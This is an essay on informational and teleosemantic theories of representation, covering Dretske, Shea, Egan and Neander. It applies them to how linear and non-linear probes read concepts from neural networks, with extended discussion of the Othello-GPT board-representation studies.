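Dretske had two further reasons to insist on a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that something is F and the information that it is G without carrying the information that it is both, since two conditions that are each 0.91 probable may be less than 0.9 probable together. He also wanted information to be good enough for knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we can't know from the mixture that the ball is red. He saw no reason to say that we have the information that it is red, and he thought any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary.

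Critics reply that hardly anything meets his standard. Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* that it is extremely difficult to find a state in nature that makes another certain, even with background conditions held fixed.

Dretske answers that we always measure information against a background we treat as stable, which he calls the channel conditions. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, or a prankster could tamper with the leads, but engineers leave such possibilities out when they call the instrument reliable. Dretske compares information with emptiness. A refrigerator with no food in it is empty, although it contains air and perhaps dust. If every molecule counted as a thing, no refrigerator would ever be empty. Likewise, if every logical possibility counted, no signal would carry information.

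This is a reasonable defence of how people talk about instruments, but it depends heavily on which possibilities count. Dretske says you can't know that Jimmy is home by seeing him come in if it could have been his twin, Johnny, even when Johnny rarely comes home so early. Dretske counts the possibility of Johnny but not that of the prankster with the voltmeter, and he admits that the choice is partly arbitrary or pragmatic.

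Chater thinks the admission does not go far enough. He argues that what a signal carries always depends on an idealisation, a choice of which possibilities to include, and that varying this choice can move Dretske's boundary between perception and cognition almost at will. In one of his examples, a footprint in a flowerbed shows that a murderer left by the window if the gardener has been busy elsewhere for two weeks, but not if the gardener could have made the footprint.

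The doorbell example has the same problem. If we treat the wiring as fixed, the sound carries the information that somebody is pressing the button. But to show that this information depends on the bell ringing, Dretske has to imagine a short circuit, which fixed wiring rules out. The two are consistent, since an engineer can rely on a part and still ask what would happen if it failed. But the claim that "the sound carries the press by way of the ringing" is incomplete until we say which links we are treating as breakable.

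The other main objection concerns error. Dretske holds that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck, so no signal can carry the information that the bell is ringing when it isn't. But beliefs can be false. Sebastián and Artiga conclude that requiring a probability of 1 rules out the typical case of misrepresentation, in which a state represents something that isn't there.

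Dretske distinguished beliefs from information and compared them to the blue patches on a map. The patches mean water because mapmakers use blue ink to carry the information that there is water, and they still mean water if a careless mapmaker prints some over dry land. Similarly, a child who learns to recognise birds acquires an internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane later triggers the same state, the child falsely believes it is a bird. According to Sebastián and Artiga, philosophers generally agree that this appeal to learning probably fails to solve the problem. It does at least separate what a state was trained to carry from what it carries on a given occasion.

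Many later theories no longer require certainty. They compare probabilities instead of setting a lower threshold, which would look arbitrary. Sebastián and Artiga reconstruct a version due to Marius Usher, on which a state represents the condition most likely to produce it, as long as no other state makes that condition more likely. This allows for error, because the most likely cause need not be present every time. But it doesn't obviously imply that the experience represents the bell rather than the eardrum's vibration. If the vibration screens off the bell from the experience, the vibration will normally be at least as likely to produce the experience as the ringing is.

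Dretske had another way to choose between conditions that occur together. All the water from which a child learns the word "water" contains oxygen, so every sample carries the information that oxygen is present. He denied that the child acquires the concept of oxygen this way, and proposed offering her rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If she doesn't call them water, she had not learned to respond to oxygen. The test works only if there are samples that have one property without the other. If a law of nature rules such samples out, on Dretske's theory no signal can carry the information that one property is present without also carrying the information that the other is. He accepts that a person can still believe the first without believing the second.

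## Which of several correlated conditions does an internal state represent?

A frog's eye contains cells that fire when a fly passes, and the firing makes the frog's tongue dart out. A passing fly is both a small, dark, moving object and food, so the firing carries information about all three. These conditions are easier to separate than water and oxygen. A frog will snap at a dark pellet moving on a wire, and it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move.

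If the firing represents food, the frog made a mistake when it snapped at the pellet. But if the firing represents something small, dark and moving, it was correct, and the frog was just unlucky that the pellet wasn't food.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea uses a simplified version of the frog case. Each cell covers one location, (x, y, z), and triggers a dart to that location when its activity crosses a threshold. The cells inhibit one another, so only one triggers a dart at a time. R is the firing of one such cell. To decide what R represents, Shea asks which content would help to explain the frog's behaviour. He gives little weight to intuitions about R's content, since nobody has any special insight into a frog's retina.

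### Shea's account

Shea starts from correlational information, his term for information in the weak sense used so far. It is exploitable if, throughout some region, one condition always raises the probability of another or always lowers it, and does so for a single reason. The region could be a habitat or a period of an animal's life.

The requirement of a single reason rules out lucky guesses. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of a harmful bacterium. Someone who learns this by falling ill may then avoid leaves of the same shade. If those leaves contain a toxin, avoiding them is wise, but only by accident, because the colour is linked to poison in plants for a different reason.

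R carries exploitable information about flies, food, small dark things and a good deal else, so this definition doesn't narrow the candidates much. Shea narrows them with the idea of a task function. An output is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the output robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
- Either someone designed the system to produce the output, or a past process stabilised it. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the output's contribution to keeping an individual organism alive.

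Catching a fly at (x, y, z) meets both conditions. Frogs can do it from different starting positions, and they are disposed to do it today partly because catching flies helped their ancestors survive.

A component of a system represents a condition if it carries *unmediated explanatory information*, or UE information, about that condition. UE information is the exploitable correlational information that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions by implementing an algorithm. A component's correlation with a condition plays a mediated role if the explanation works only with the help of a further correlation between that condition and another one.

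To apply this to the frog, we have to explain why frogs came to dart at (x, y, z) when R occurs. If we start from the correlation between R and small dark things, it is unclear why grabbing them would keep a frog alive until we add that most small dark things in its surroundings are flies. The role of the first correlation is therefore mediated by the second. If we start from the correlation between R and nutritious flying objects, we need no further correlation, because the frog swallows the object and is nourished by it. On Shea's account, R represents something like a nutritious flying object at (x, y, z).

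The same reasoning excludes the pattern of light and shadow on the retina. R may correlate more closely with this pattern than with flies, but the pattern helps to explain the frog's survival only because such patterns usually come from flies. Shea chooses neither the strongest correlation nor the most general description of success. "Something that promotes the frog's fitness" would restate that catching flies was good for frogs without explaining why.

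The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't distinguish between flies and little black things if the two always coincided in the frog's history. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that the frogs survived because what they ate was nutritious, not because it was small and black.

A state can therefore represent something that has no part in causing it. Shea discusses an imaginary case by Paul Pietroski, in which creatures called kimus are attracted to the red light of the setting sun. They climb hills at dusk to follow it, and so avoid the snorfs, which hunt in the valleys. Pietroski thought that the kimus must represent redness, since nothing in them responds to snorfs. Shea holds that if the kimus are as simple as the frog, they represent the direction free of snorfs. Many readers will find that hard to accept, but he thinks they are probably imagining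 that the kimus consciously see red, which is not part of the simple case.

### A robot on a workbench

Shea also describes a toy robot that moves along a straight line until it reaches a power source. One internal quantity, r, correlates with the robot's position, and another, t, with the position of the power source. The robot computes δ = t − r, which correlates with the remaining distance, and uses δ to set a fourth quantity, a, which controls its velocity.

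Suppose the power source is 80 centimetres along the bench and the robot is at 30. Then t is 80, r is 30 and δ is 50, so the robot sets off towards the power source. It slows down as δ shrinks, and stops when δ reaches 0. If somebody pushes the robot to 95, δ becomes −15 and the robot comes back. Reaching the power source is therefore a robust outcome.

It becomes a task function once the robot has a suitable history. In one version, t changes at random until the robot happens to recharge, which fixes t at its current value. From then on the robot returns to the same place. An exact copy formed by chance in an earthquake would behave the same way, but on Shea's account its behaviour would not count as success or failure until it had a history of its own.

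Suppose that light falls on the bench from one side and grows dimmer along it. Then r correlates with both the robot's position and the brightness there, and t correlates with the brightness at the power source. We could use the correlations with brightness to explain how the robot reaches the power source, but only by adding that brightness varies with distance along the bench. The explanation that uses position doesn't need that addition, so r represents position.

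This content also explains the robot's failures. If interference makes r read 10 too high, the robot stops at 70 instead of 80, because it has misrepresented where it is. Shea thinks the main point of talking about representations is that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure.

He adds an evidential test, a fallible way to find out which correlation is the UE information. For a given component, we look for the condition in the environment whose correlation with it should most increase the chance of success if strengthened, and most reduce it if weakened. For example, suppose that when r is in a certain state, the robot is at the corresponding position 95 per cent of the time. If we raised this to 100 per cent, the robot would reach the power source more often. Strengthening the correlation between r and the brightness of the light would help less,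 because brightness is an imperfect guide to position.

Shea has to restrict the test to natural properties. Otherwise the best candidate for what r represents would be something like "the robot is at this position and there is no noise anywhere in the system", because a perfect correlation with that condition would make success even more likely. The test can also fail when a backup mechanism keeps performance from dropping as a correlation weakens.

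Shea's account gives no clear answer for part of ALCOVE, a small neural network from 1992 that models how people sort objects into categories. Shea imagines that the network has been trained to put objects into box A or box B. Training gives the network a task function because it replaces connections that lead to wrong choices and keeps those that lead to right ones. The input units respond to features such as size and brightness, each unit in the middle layer responds to one particular object from training, and the output units respond to the category.

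An active middle unit raises the probability that its own object is present, that the object has certain visible features and that it belongs to category A. Strengthening the unit's correlation with the object would improve the sorting as much as strengthening its correlation with the category, because confusing two objects that belong in the same box does no harm. The evidential test therefore can't settle which of the two the unit represents. Shea concludes that it represents the individual object, because the network sorts objects by first identifying them individually, and an explanation in which both layers represent the category would leave out this step. He concludes this even though the unit correlates more strongly with the visible features than with the object. Someone could still decode the category from the middle layer, because each object belongs to only one category.

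### How much the account leaves undecided

Shea accepts that his account does not always pick out a single content. "Fly", meaning the biological group, and "flying nutritious object" explain the frog's survival about equally well, and both correlate with R for a single reason. He says R represents something "flyish" and doubts that such a simple system could support a finer distinction. Similarly, the robot's t could represent the location of a power source or of something worth reaching.

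He does exclude some alternatives. Even if a population of frogs had only ever eaten three species of fly, R would not represent "species one, two or three", because a list like that is a poor candidate for a cause. R also doesn't represent the presence of air or normal gravity, although no frog could catch a fly without them, because causal explanations generally leave out such background conditions.

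This much indeterminacy seems tolerable. A frog whose only response is to dart its tongue does nothing that would distinguish flies from flying food. According to Shea, systems with more parts have more determinate contents because the content of each part has to fit what the others do. But the account should at least determine whether the frog's state represents food or small dark things, since a small dark thing may not feed the frog. Shea's critics doubt that it can.

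### Is "unmediated" in the eye of the beholder?

Frances Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, accepts that all these correlations are objective but objects that there are too many of them. The presence of a fly causes R, but so does the presence of a small dark moving thing or a nutritious flying object. She sees no sense in which R is more directly related to food than to the others, and argues that the frog exploits all these relations equally.

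An explanation that mentions food does need fewer steps, but Egan thinks this is only because the theorist has already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. Shea wrote that without the further correlation between black things and flies, it would be "opaque" how the frog benefits. Egan objects that what is opaque depends on the people who want the explanation. Shea's theory is supposed to be naturalistic, explaining content without presupposing anyone's interpretations or interests, so it can't let theorists' preference for transparent explanations decide what a frog represents.

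In his published reply to critics of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea answers that "unmediated" describes the causal explanation of how a behaviour became established. He says Egan mistakenly took it to describe the correlation between the internal state and the world.

Shea's example is a rat in a maze. When the rat is at a location L, a place cell in its brain fires and the rat sets off in a direction that leads efficiently to food, which reinforces the behaviour. The cell's firing correlates with the rat's being at L, with a little black dot on the floor there, and with a particular arrangement of landmarks in view. But the rat reached the food because it set off in that direction from L. The dot and the view did not make that direction the right one, and they help explain the rat's success only when we add that they make it likely that the rat is at L. Shea compares this with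 weighing. Larger objects are usually heavier, but an object tips the scales because of its mass, whichever explanation people prefer.

This is a good reply to the charge that the distinction corresponds to no real difference. Egan's three causal claims are about what makes the cell fire, and looking small and dark helped to do that. Shea's claims are about what happened after the tongue went out, and looking small and dark is not what fed the frog.

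However, the reply doesn't explain why content should follow the causes of survival instead of the causes of firing, which are also objective. Shea prefers the causes of survival because he wants contents to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, and someone who wanted to explain something else might choose differently. A weaker form of Egan's objection therefore remains. Once we have decided what representation is for, the facts determine whether a correlation is mediated, but they may not determine what representation is for.

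Robert Rupert (2021), in a symposium paper also called *Representation in Cognitive Science*, questions Shea's choice of what to explain. He argues that cognitive science tries to explain why people's behaviour differs from what chance would produce, whether or not the behaviour is successful. For example, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it may be more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture. Psychologists would probably explain this by citing representations, although it's hard to say what the person has succeeded or failed at. Shea offers only a sufficient condition for content, so cases like this don't refute him, but they suggest that his account covers only part of the subject.

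Egan also objects, more radically, that the correlations, the internal processing and the history already explain the frog's success, and that saying R represents food adds nothing essential. In her view, content is a convenient gloss that scientists put on these facts. Shea answers that the history of stabilisation, not correlations alone, determines which of the frog's reliable effects count as successes. Egan could include that history among the causal facts and still regard the word "represents" as a gloss. Even so, both of them need to know which correlation the gloss should pick out.

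### The toad's opposite verdict

Karen Neander, a philosopher who also grounded content in biological function, reached a different conclusion in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). She examined hunting in toads, whose nervous systems scientists have studied closely.

Egan summarises the findings in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*. Three kinds of cell carry signals from the toad's retina and respond differently to moving things, but their responses do not match the toad's behaviour. The signals are then processed in the optic tectum, part of the midbrain, where the firing of T5-2 cells makes the toad turn towards its prey without any further processing. These cells respond to "wormlike" stimuli, which have a constant width and move in the direction of their longest side, such as a strip of card moving lengthways. They do not fire in response to toad food that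 doesn't fit this description.

Neander concluded that T5-2 cells represent a moving wormlike thing at a particular location. The review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* attributes two principles to her. A perceptual representation must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and visual content must be something the brain can extract from the retina by further processing. Shape and motion meet both requirements. Whether something is nutritious affects the cells only if it also affects how the thing looks.

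She also rejected a suggestion by Dretske that a state represents whatever is most probable when the state occurs. A less specific condition is always at least as probable as a more specific one, so on this suggestion the toad would represent only that something was in a large area, although it can locate its prey much more exactly.

These arguments rest on a view about what the science is for. In a passage that Egan quotes, Neander says that an information-processing approach to vision mainly aims to explain visual processing, not why the capacity evolved. To understand how a toad detects prey, researchers need to know what its cells respond to. Egan thinks this settles the argument in Neander's favor among those who ground content in function, though she also argues that the explanation doesn't need the notion of function either.

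Shea replies that how a toad tracks its prey is a separate question from what it represents. An animal may represent something it can detect only by imperfect signs. Neander had argued that when a frog snaps at a black pellet, its detection system has not malfunctioned and so has not made an error. Shea answers that even if every part of the animal works properly, a state can be wrong because the surroundings differ from those in which the behaviour became established.

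Shea adds that the contents Neander assigns explain failure poorly. A toad that moves to a place full of little dark moving things that are not food will go hungry, even though, on Neander's view, its cells represent those things correctly every time. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Neander can reply that the toad is right about what is in front of it and goes hungry because such things are no longer food. Similarly, we could explain why the driver towing a trailer ran out of fuel early without saying that the fuel gauge was wrong. Shea can object that this explanation depends on a further correlation, but that counts against it only for someone who already accepts his test.

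The two sides are closer on real animals than on the simplified frog. In his reply to critics, Shea notes that an early visual signal usually serves several purposes, which would favour a content like "little black thing", since the same appearance may matter for more than one kind of behaviour. Recordings from T5-2 cells can't settle the rest of the dispute, because both sides agree about what the cells respond to but disagree about whether that determines what they represent.

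### Two senses of "direct"

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "direct". *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* outlines Dretske's test for primary representation, which is whether information about one condition depends on a link with another. This test concerns the route by which information arrives, while Shea's concerns which condition explains success. The two tests can give opposite answers, as the example of a frog in an imaginary pond shows.

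Suppose we watch one spot in the pond for 1,000 short intervals. In 100 of them, a small dark thing moves past. Ninety of these things are flies and ten are drifting seeds. In another ten, a pale moth passes, which is food but not dark. The frog's cell fires when, and only when, a small dark thing passes, and the frog catches everything it darts at.

Food is present in 100 of the 1,000 intervals, so its probability is 0.1. When the cell fires, that probability rises to 0.9. The probability of a small dark thing is also 0.1 and rises to 1. The firing therefore carries information about both.

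Now we break the link between being dark and being food. A hundred small dark things still pass, but only ten are flies and ninety are seeds. Pale moths pass in 90 of the other 900 intervals. Food is as common as before, but it is no more common among dark things than elsewhere:

| | Original pond | Altered pond |
|---|---|---|
| P(small dark thing) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(small dark thing, given firing) | 1 | 1 |
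| P(food) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(food, given firing) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Meals from 100 darts | 90 | 10 |

By Dretske's test, the small dark thing is the more direct of the two. In the altered pond, the firing still makes a small dark thing certain, but it no longer carries any information about food. The information about food had arrived through the information about small dark things, just as information about the button arrives through the bell. (The pattern on the retina would be more direct still.)

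By Shea's test, the firing's correlation with food explains the frog's success more directly than its correlation with small dark things does. The frog gets ninety meals in the original pond and ten in the altered one. The correlation with small dark things is perfect in both ponds, so it can't explain the difference. The correlation with food falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the number of meals falls with it. If frogs evolved in the original pond, then on Shea's account the firing still represents food after the change and is wrong ninety times in a hundred, while on Neander's account it is never wrong.

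Because we defined success as getting food, success is bound to follow the correlation with food. This may make the result seem too easy, and it is close to what Egan suspected. But natural selection favored frogs that got food before any theorist defined success that way. If frogs could live on small dark things whatever they were made of, the tests would give the same result.

Shea gives a more natural case in which the two senses differ. A rainforest frog lays its eggs in small pools of water, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants. It finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants, and so gets its information about water through the plants. But a pool outside a plant would suit the eggs just as well. Shea concludes that the frog represents the location of water, not of pitcher plants.

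### Which sense applies to a probe

A successful probe does not show that a concept is direct in either sense, as with the category that someone could decode from ALCOVE's middle layer. Shea makes a similar point about neuroscience. Researchers look for patterns of brain activity that correlate with particular stimuli, and he thinks they often assume, without saying so, that this correlational information matters only if the brain uses it. Differences in the timing of signals might carry a lot of information about a stimulus, but this would be of no interest if later neurons could not detect them.

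We need Dretske's sense of "direct" to ask whether a probe reads a concept off other things that a network represents, because the question is how the probe gets its information. We can test the probe that finds nouns by word frequency on words chosen so that nouns are no rarer than other words. If it does no better than guessing, its information about nouns came through frequency. We don't need to know what the network was trained to do, or whether it uses the information.

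The claim that one of the network's features represents nouns is different, and on Shea's account it needs the explanatory sense. We would have to know what later layers do with the feature and why training kept it. Imagine a feature that responds only to how rare a word is. Later layers use it to predict that a verb will come next, and training kept it because that prediction is usually correct when the word is a noun. The feature carries information about nouns only through frequency, so that information is not direct in Dretske's sense. But the feature's usefulness depends on nouns, as the frog's survival depends on food, so "noun" would be the better candidate for its content on Shea's account. Its response to the rare preposition "betwixt" would then be an error, like the frog's response to a pellet. So on this account, even an experiment showing that a probe had found nouns only through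 word frequency would not show that the network fails to represent nouns.

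## Why can a probe find a concept that has no feature of its own?

A linear probe learns its weights from a researcher's labels, so its direction need not match any of the network's features. It can therefore detect a concept that has no feature of its own, either because the concept correlates with something the network represents or because the probe can combine several such things to construct the concept.

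### Correlation

Suppose a network processes restaurant reviews, and at one layer its activations record a single fact about each review, whether it contains an exclamation mark. A researcher wants to know if the network represents which reviews are favourable. She collects 1,000 reviews, half of them favourable:

| | Exclamation mark | No exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 450 | 50 |
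| Unfavourable | 50 | 450 |

The best possible probe outputs "favourable" whenever the activations record an exclamation mark. It is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It will also score about 90 per cent on new reviews from the same source, so the usual precaution of testing a probe on new examples doesn't reveal the problem.

She then collects another 1,000 reviews in which exclamation marks are unrelated to the verdict, so that each cell of the table contains 250. The same probe's score drops to 50 per cent. Training a new probe on these reviews doesn't help, because the activations differ only in whether they record an exclamation mark. The retraining is still useful, because the first probe's drop alone wouldn't rule out a separate feature for favourable reviews. That probe might have relied on exclamation marks even if the network had such a feature.

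We can also measure how much the activations hold about the verdict. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines the mutual information between two variables as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H is entropy, the average surprise in learning a variable's value. Let B be whether the review is favourable, and h the activations. In the first set of reviews both verdicts are equally common, so H(B) is 1 bit. Once we know h, one verdict is 90 per cent likely, which leaves

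H(B | h) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The activations therefore hold about 0.53 bits about B, more than half of what there is to know. Let A be whether the review has an exclamation mark. Once we know A, however, the activations hold no further information about B. Of the 500 reviews with an exclamation mark, 450 are favourable, and nothing in the activations distinguishes them from the other 50.

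Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, and positive mutual information is only the first. The system must also be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the thing represented, and the internal state must play a causal part in that behaviour. The network in the example meets the first condition for favourable reviews even if it never uses the information.

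### Composition

Now imagine a network that has features for three countries. Each is at 1 for places in its own country and at 0 for all others, and the network represents nothing else about where places are. The three countries supply equal numbers of places. Their mean latitudes are 60, 40 and 20 degrees north, and within each country the latitudes have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. A linear probe for latitude can compute

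predicted latitude = 60x₁ + 40x₂ + 20x₃,

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three features. This puts every place at the mean latitude of its country.

The usual score for such a probe is R², the share of the variance in latitude that its predictions account for. The variance between the country means is (20² + 0² + 20²)/3, or about 266.7, and the variance within each country is 5², or 25. So

R² = 266.7 / (266.7 + 25) ≈ 0.91.

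The network doesn't represent latitude, even though the probe scores 0.91. The probe predicts 60 degrees for every place in the northern country, and its R² within that country is 0. The information that one country lies north of another came from the researcher's labels. With other labels, a probe on the same three features would successfully predict anything that varies mostly between countries, such as rainfall or the price of bread.

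If the network also had features for provinces, each so narrow that latitude varied within it by only about 1 degree, R² would rise to about 0.997. So a high score alone doesn't rule out that the probe is adding up place names. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), a study of a network that learned a board game, describes linear probes as a good measure of how accessible something is in the activations, but a poor way to separate things that overlap or combine.

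The features a probe combines need not each correlate with the concept. For example, a place's expected latitude is 40 degrees whether or not it is in the middle country, but the probe needs the middle-country feature to separate that country from the other two.

### Screening off

In both examples, what the network represents screens off the concept from the activations, as the ringing of a bell can screen off the button from the sound. If A is what the network represents and B is the concept, this means that

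P(B | A, h) = P(B | A).

When this holds, no probe of any kind can predict B from the activations better than someone who knew only A could. Researchers can check this by holding A fixed, testing the first probe only on reviews with an exclamation mark and the second only on places in one country. If the activations still help to predict B, some of the information must come from something other than A. That could be something nobody measured, such as the length of the review, so the result isn't yet evidence of a feature for B.

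The criterion fails when A determines B. Suppose a network has seven features for the days of the week and an eighth for weekends, which later layers use to predict opening hours. Once we know the day, we know whether it is a weekend, so the activations add no information about that. The day therefore screens off the weekend from the activations, just as it would if the eighth feature did not exist. Screening off rules out a feature that follows B more closely than A does, but only when B can vary while A stays the same.

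### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-studied real case of composition has this difficulty, and it involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs to their own colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares the players had chosen, without the board or the rules, and its task was to predict a legal next move, not necessarily a good one. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memory alone can't account for this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed from the training data every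 game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27 per cent or so for linear probes on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which have an extra layer between the activations and the answer, were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time on the trained network, compared with about a quarter of the time on the untrained one. They concluded that the trained network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

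The linear probes' poor score is close to what we would expect if they couldn't detect colour at all. Averaged over a game, about 53 per cent of squares are empty. These are easy to identify because, apart from the four centre squares, which start with discs on them, a square is empty if it isn't in the list of moves. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the discs on the other 47 per cent would be right about 76 per cent of the time.

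Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of networks, found out why. His *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron that responded to white on one square and black on another after odd moves, and to the opposite colours after even ones. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on where the mover's discs and the opponent's discs are. Swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. So the network had learned whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, which researchers call "mine", or to the opponent, "yours".

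Colour is the product of this and whose turn it is. Let s be +1 for a disc of mine and −1 for one of yours, and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, then colour = s × p:

| Player to move | Disc | p | s | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | yours | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | mine | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
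| White | yours | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

A linear probe on s and p computes us + vp + b, with weights u and v and offset b. To read colour correctly, its output must be positive in both black rows and negative in both white rows. The outputs in the black rows are u + v + b and −u − v + b, which add up to 2b, so b must be positive. The outputs in the white rows are −u + v + b and u − v + b, which also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No choice of weights and offset can therefore give the correct sign in all four rows. If the four rows are equally common, neither s nor p alone carries any information about colour, although together they determine it.

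A non-linear probe needs only two hidden units to compute colour. Each passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. If the first unit receives s + p and the second receives −(s + p), their outputs add up to 2 when s and p are equal and to 0 when they differ. Subtracting 1 gives the colour. Nanda speculated that the original probe had learned something like this. He also found that a linear probe trained only on odd moves or only on even ones could read colour almost perfectly. That fits the explanation, because p is then constant and colour is either s or −s.

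The result was not a foregone conclusion. Nanda reports that Chris Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was doing a computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation really was non-linear. Wattenberg then joined the follow-up. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the probes on 1,000 new games. At their best layers, they scored as follows:

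| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common state of each square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A separate study found nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", rising from 90.8 per cent at the first layer to 99.5 per cent near the end. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer version of the network.

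So a non-linear probe can find "black" in Othello-GPT very accurately, although the network appears to have no direction for it. Screening off couldn't have established this, because once you know whose turn it is, a disc's colour determines whose disc it is and vice versa (s = colour × p). The evidence that the network represents whose disc it is rather than its colour is that a linear probe can read "mine" but not "black". The network could still have a non-linear code for colour as well, but such a code has no obvious use in finding legal moves, which is all the network has to do.

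### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues had also tested whether the network used the information their probe found. They adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe classified one square as a different colour, then looked at which moves the network predicted. The predictions mostly became legal for the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

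Nanda and colleagues repeated this with a much simpler change. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the mover's, they added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine" on that square to the activations at each layer. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 2.72 errors when they changed nothing, 0.12 with the older method and 0.10 with the new one. When they erased a disc instead of turning it over, the averages were 2.73, 0.11 and 0.02.

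These are strong results, but the earlier experiment could not have shown that the network represents black and white. Changing one square does not change whose turn it is, so changing a disc's color also changes whether it is mine or yours. Both interpretations therefore predict the same new set of legal moves. The intervention was good evidence that the network used something the probe had found, but not that the researchers had described it correctly.

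Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They also give a harder example, in which a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that the choice may be subjective. On an account like Shea's, it would matter that later layers need the squared distance to calculate the force, which may be a reason to choose the second description.

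### A board made of local rules

"Mine" is a better candidate than "black" for a concept with features of its own, but the network still has to compute it from the list of moves. It seems to do much of this with small rules about particular squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues describe one such rule in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which earlier researchers had found in a neuron near the start of the network. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". As stated, the rule doesn't depend on whose discs were on B4 and C4 before the move, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

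Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activity from a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. Many of these neurons detect a line of discs that makes one particular move legal. When the researchers replaced neurons with the output of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately.

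They also turned off the neurons for one line at a time. If the rules are right, this should hurt the prediction of a move much more when that line makes the move legal than when a different line does. For the 48 squares outside the central area, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the positions where the chosen line made it legal, and in 0.76 per cent of those where a different line did. This tenfold difference supports the rules. But in most positions the network still gave the move a good deal of probability, so it must have had other ways to find the move.

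A mechanism broader than a list of local rules may supplement them. Maar (2025), in *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, studied how the network carries the ownership of discs forward. According to Singh and colleagues, this work identified "flip" circuits that apply across the board and pass changes of ownership from one move to the next, which their own trees can't capture.

"Mine" isn't derived in the way that "black" is, even though many local rules contribute to the direction for one square. The experiments with altered boards indicate that later layers respond to the total of these contributions, so the network itself combines them. A network would be doing the same if it added its features for being an animal and for living in people's houses, and then acted on the sum. As far as anyone has shown, only the probe combines the features that make up "black".

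The case is weaker for the board as a whole. The board diagram that researchers decode from the activations is 64 separate readings that they have arranged in a square. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network doesn't always work out every square before it picks moves. From about the thirtieth move, they could often read the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Perhaps simpler rules are enough by then, because fewer squares remain empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. Altering a disc late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, against 1.988 without the change. So the network apparently uses its features for individual squares even when it also has a shortcut.

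### Othello since 2025

The early results came from one small network, and more recent experiments have tested how much the results depend on that network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) varied the rules of Othello. In one of their games, players remove trapped discs instead of turning them over, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the mover's own discs. Linear probes could still read "mine", "yours" and "empty" accurately, which makes sense because the legal moves still depend on whose disc is whose. In networks that had learned both this game and ordinary Othello, the probe directions for the two games were only moderately similar. But adding directions from one game's probe changed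 the network's predictions in the other game almost as effectively as adding directions from that other game's own probe. The researchers added the directions at all eight layers at once, and they warn that this may be stronger than necessary.

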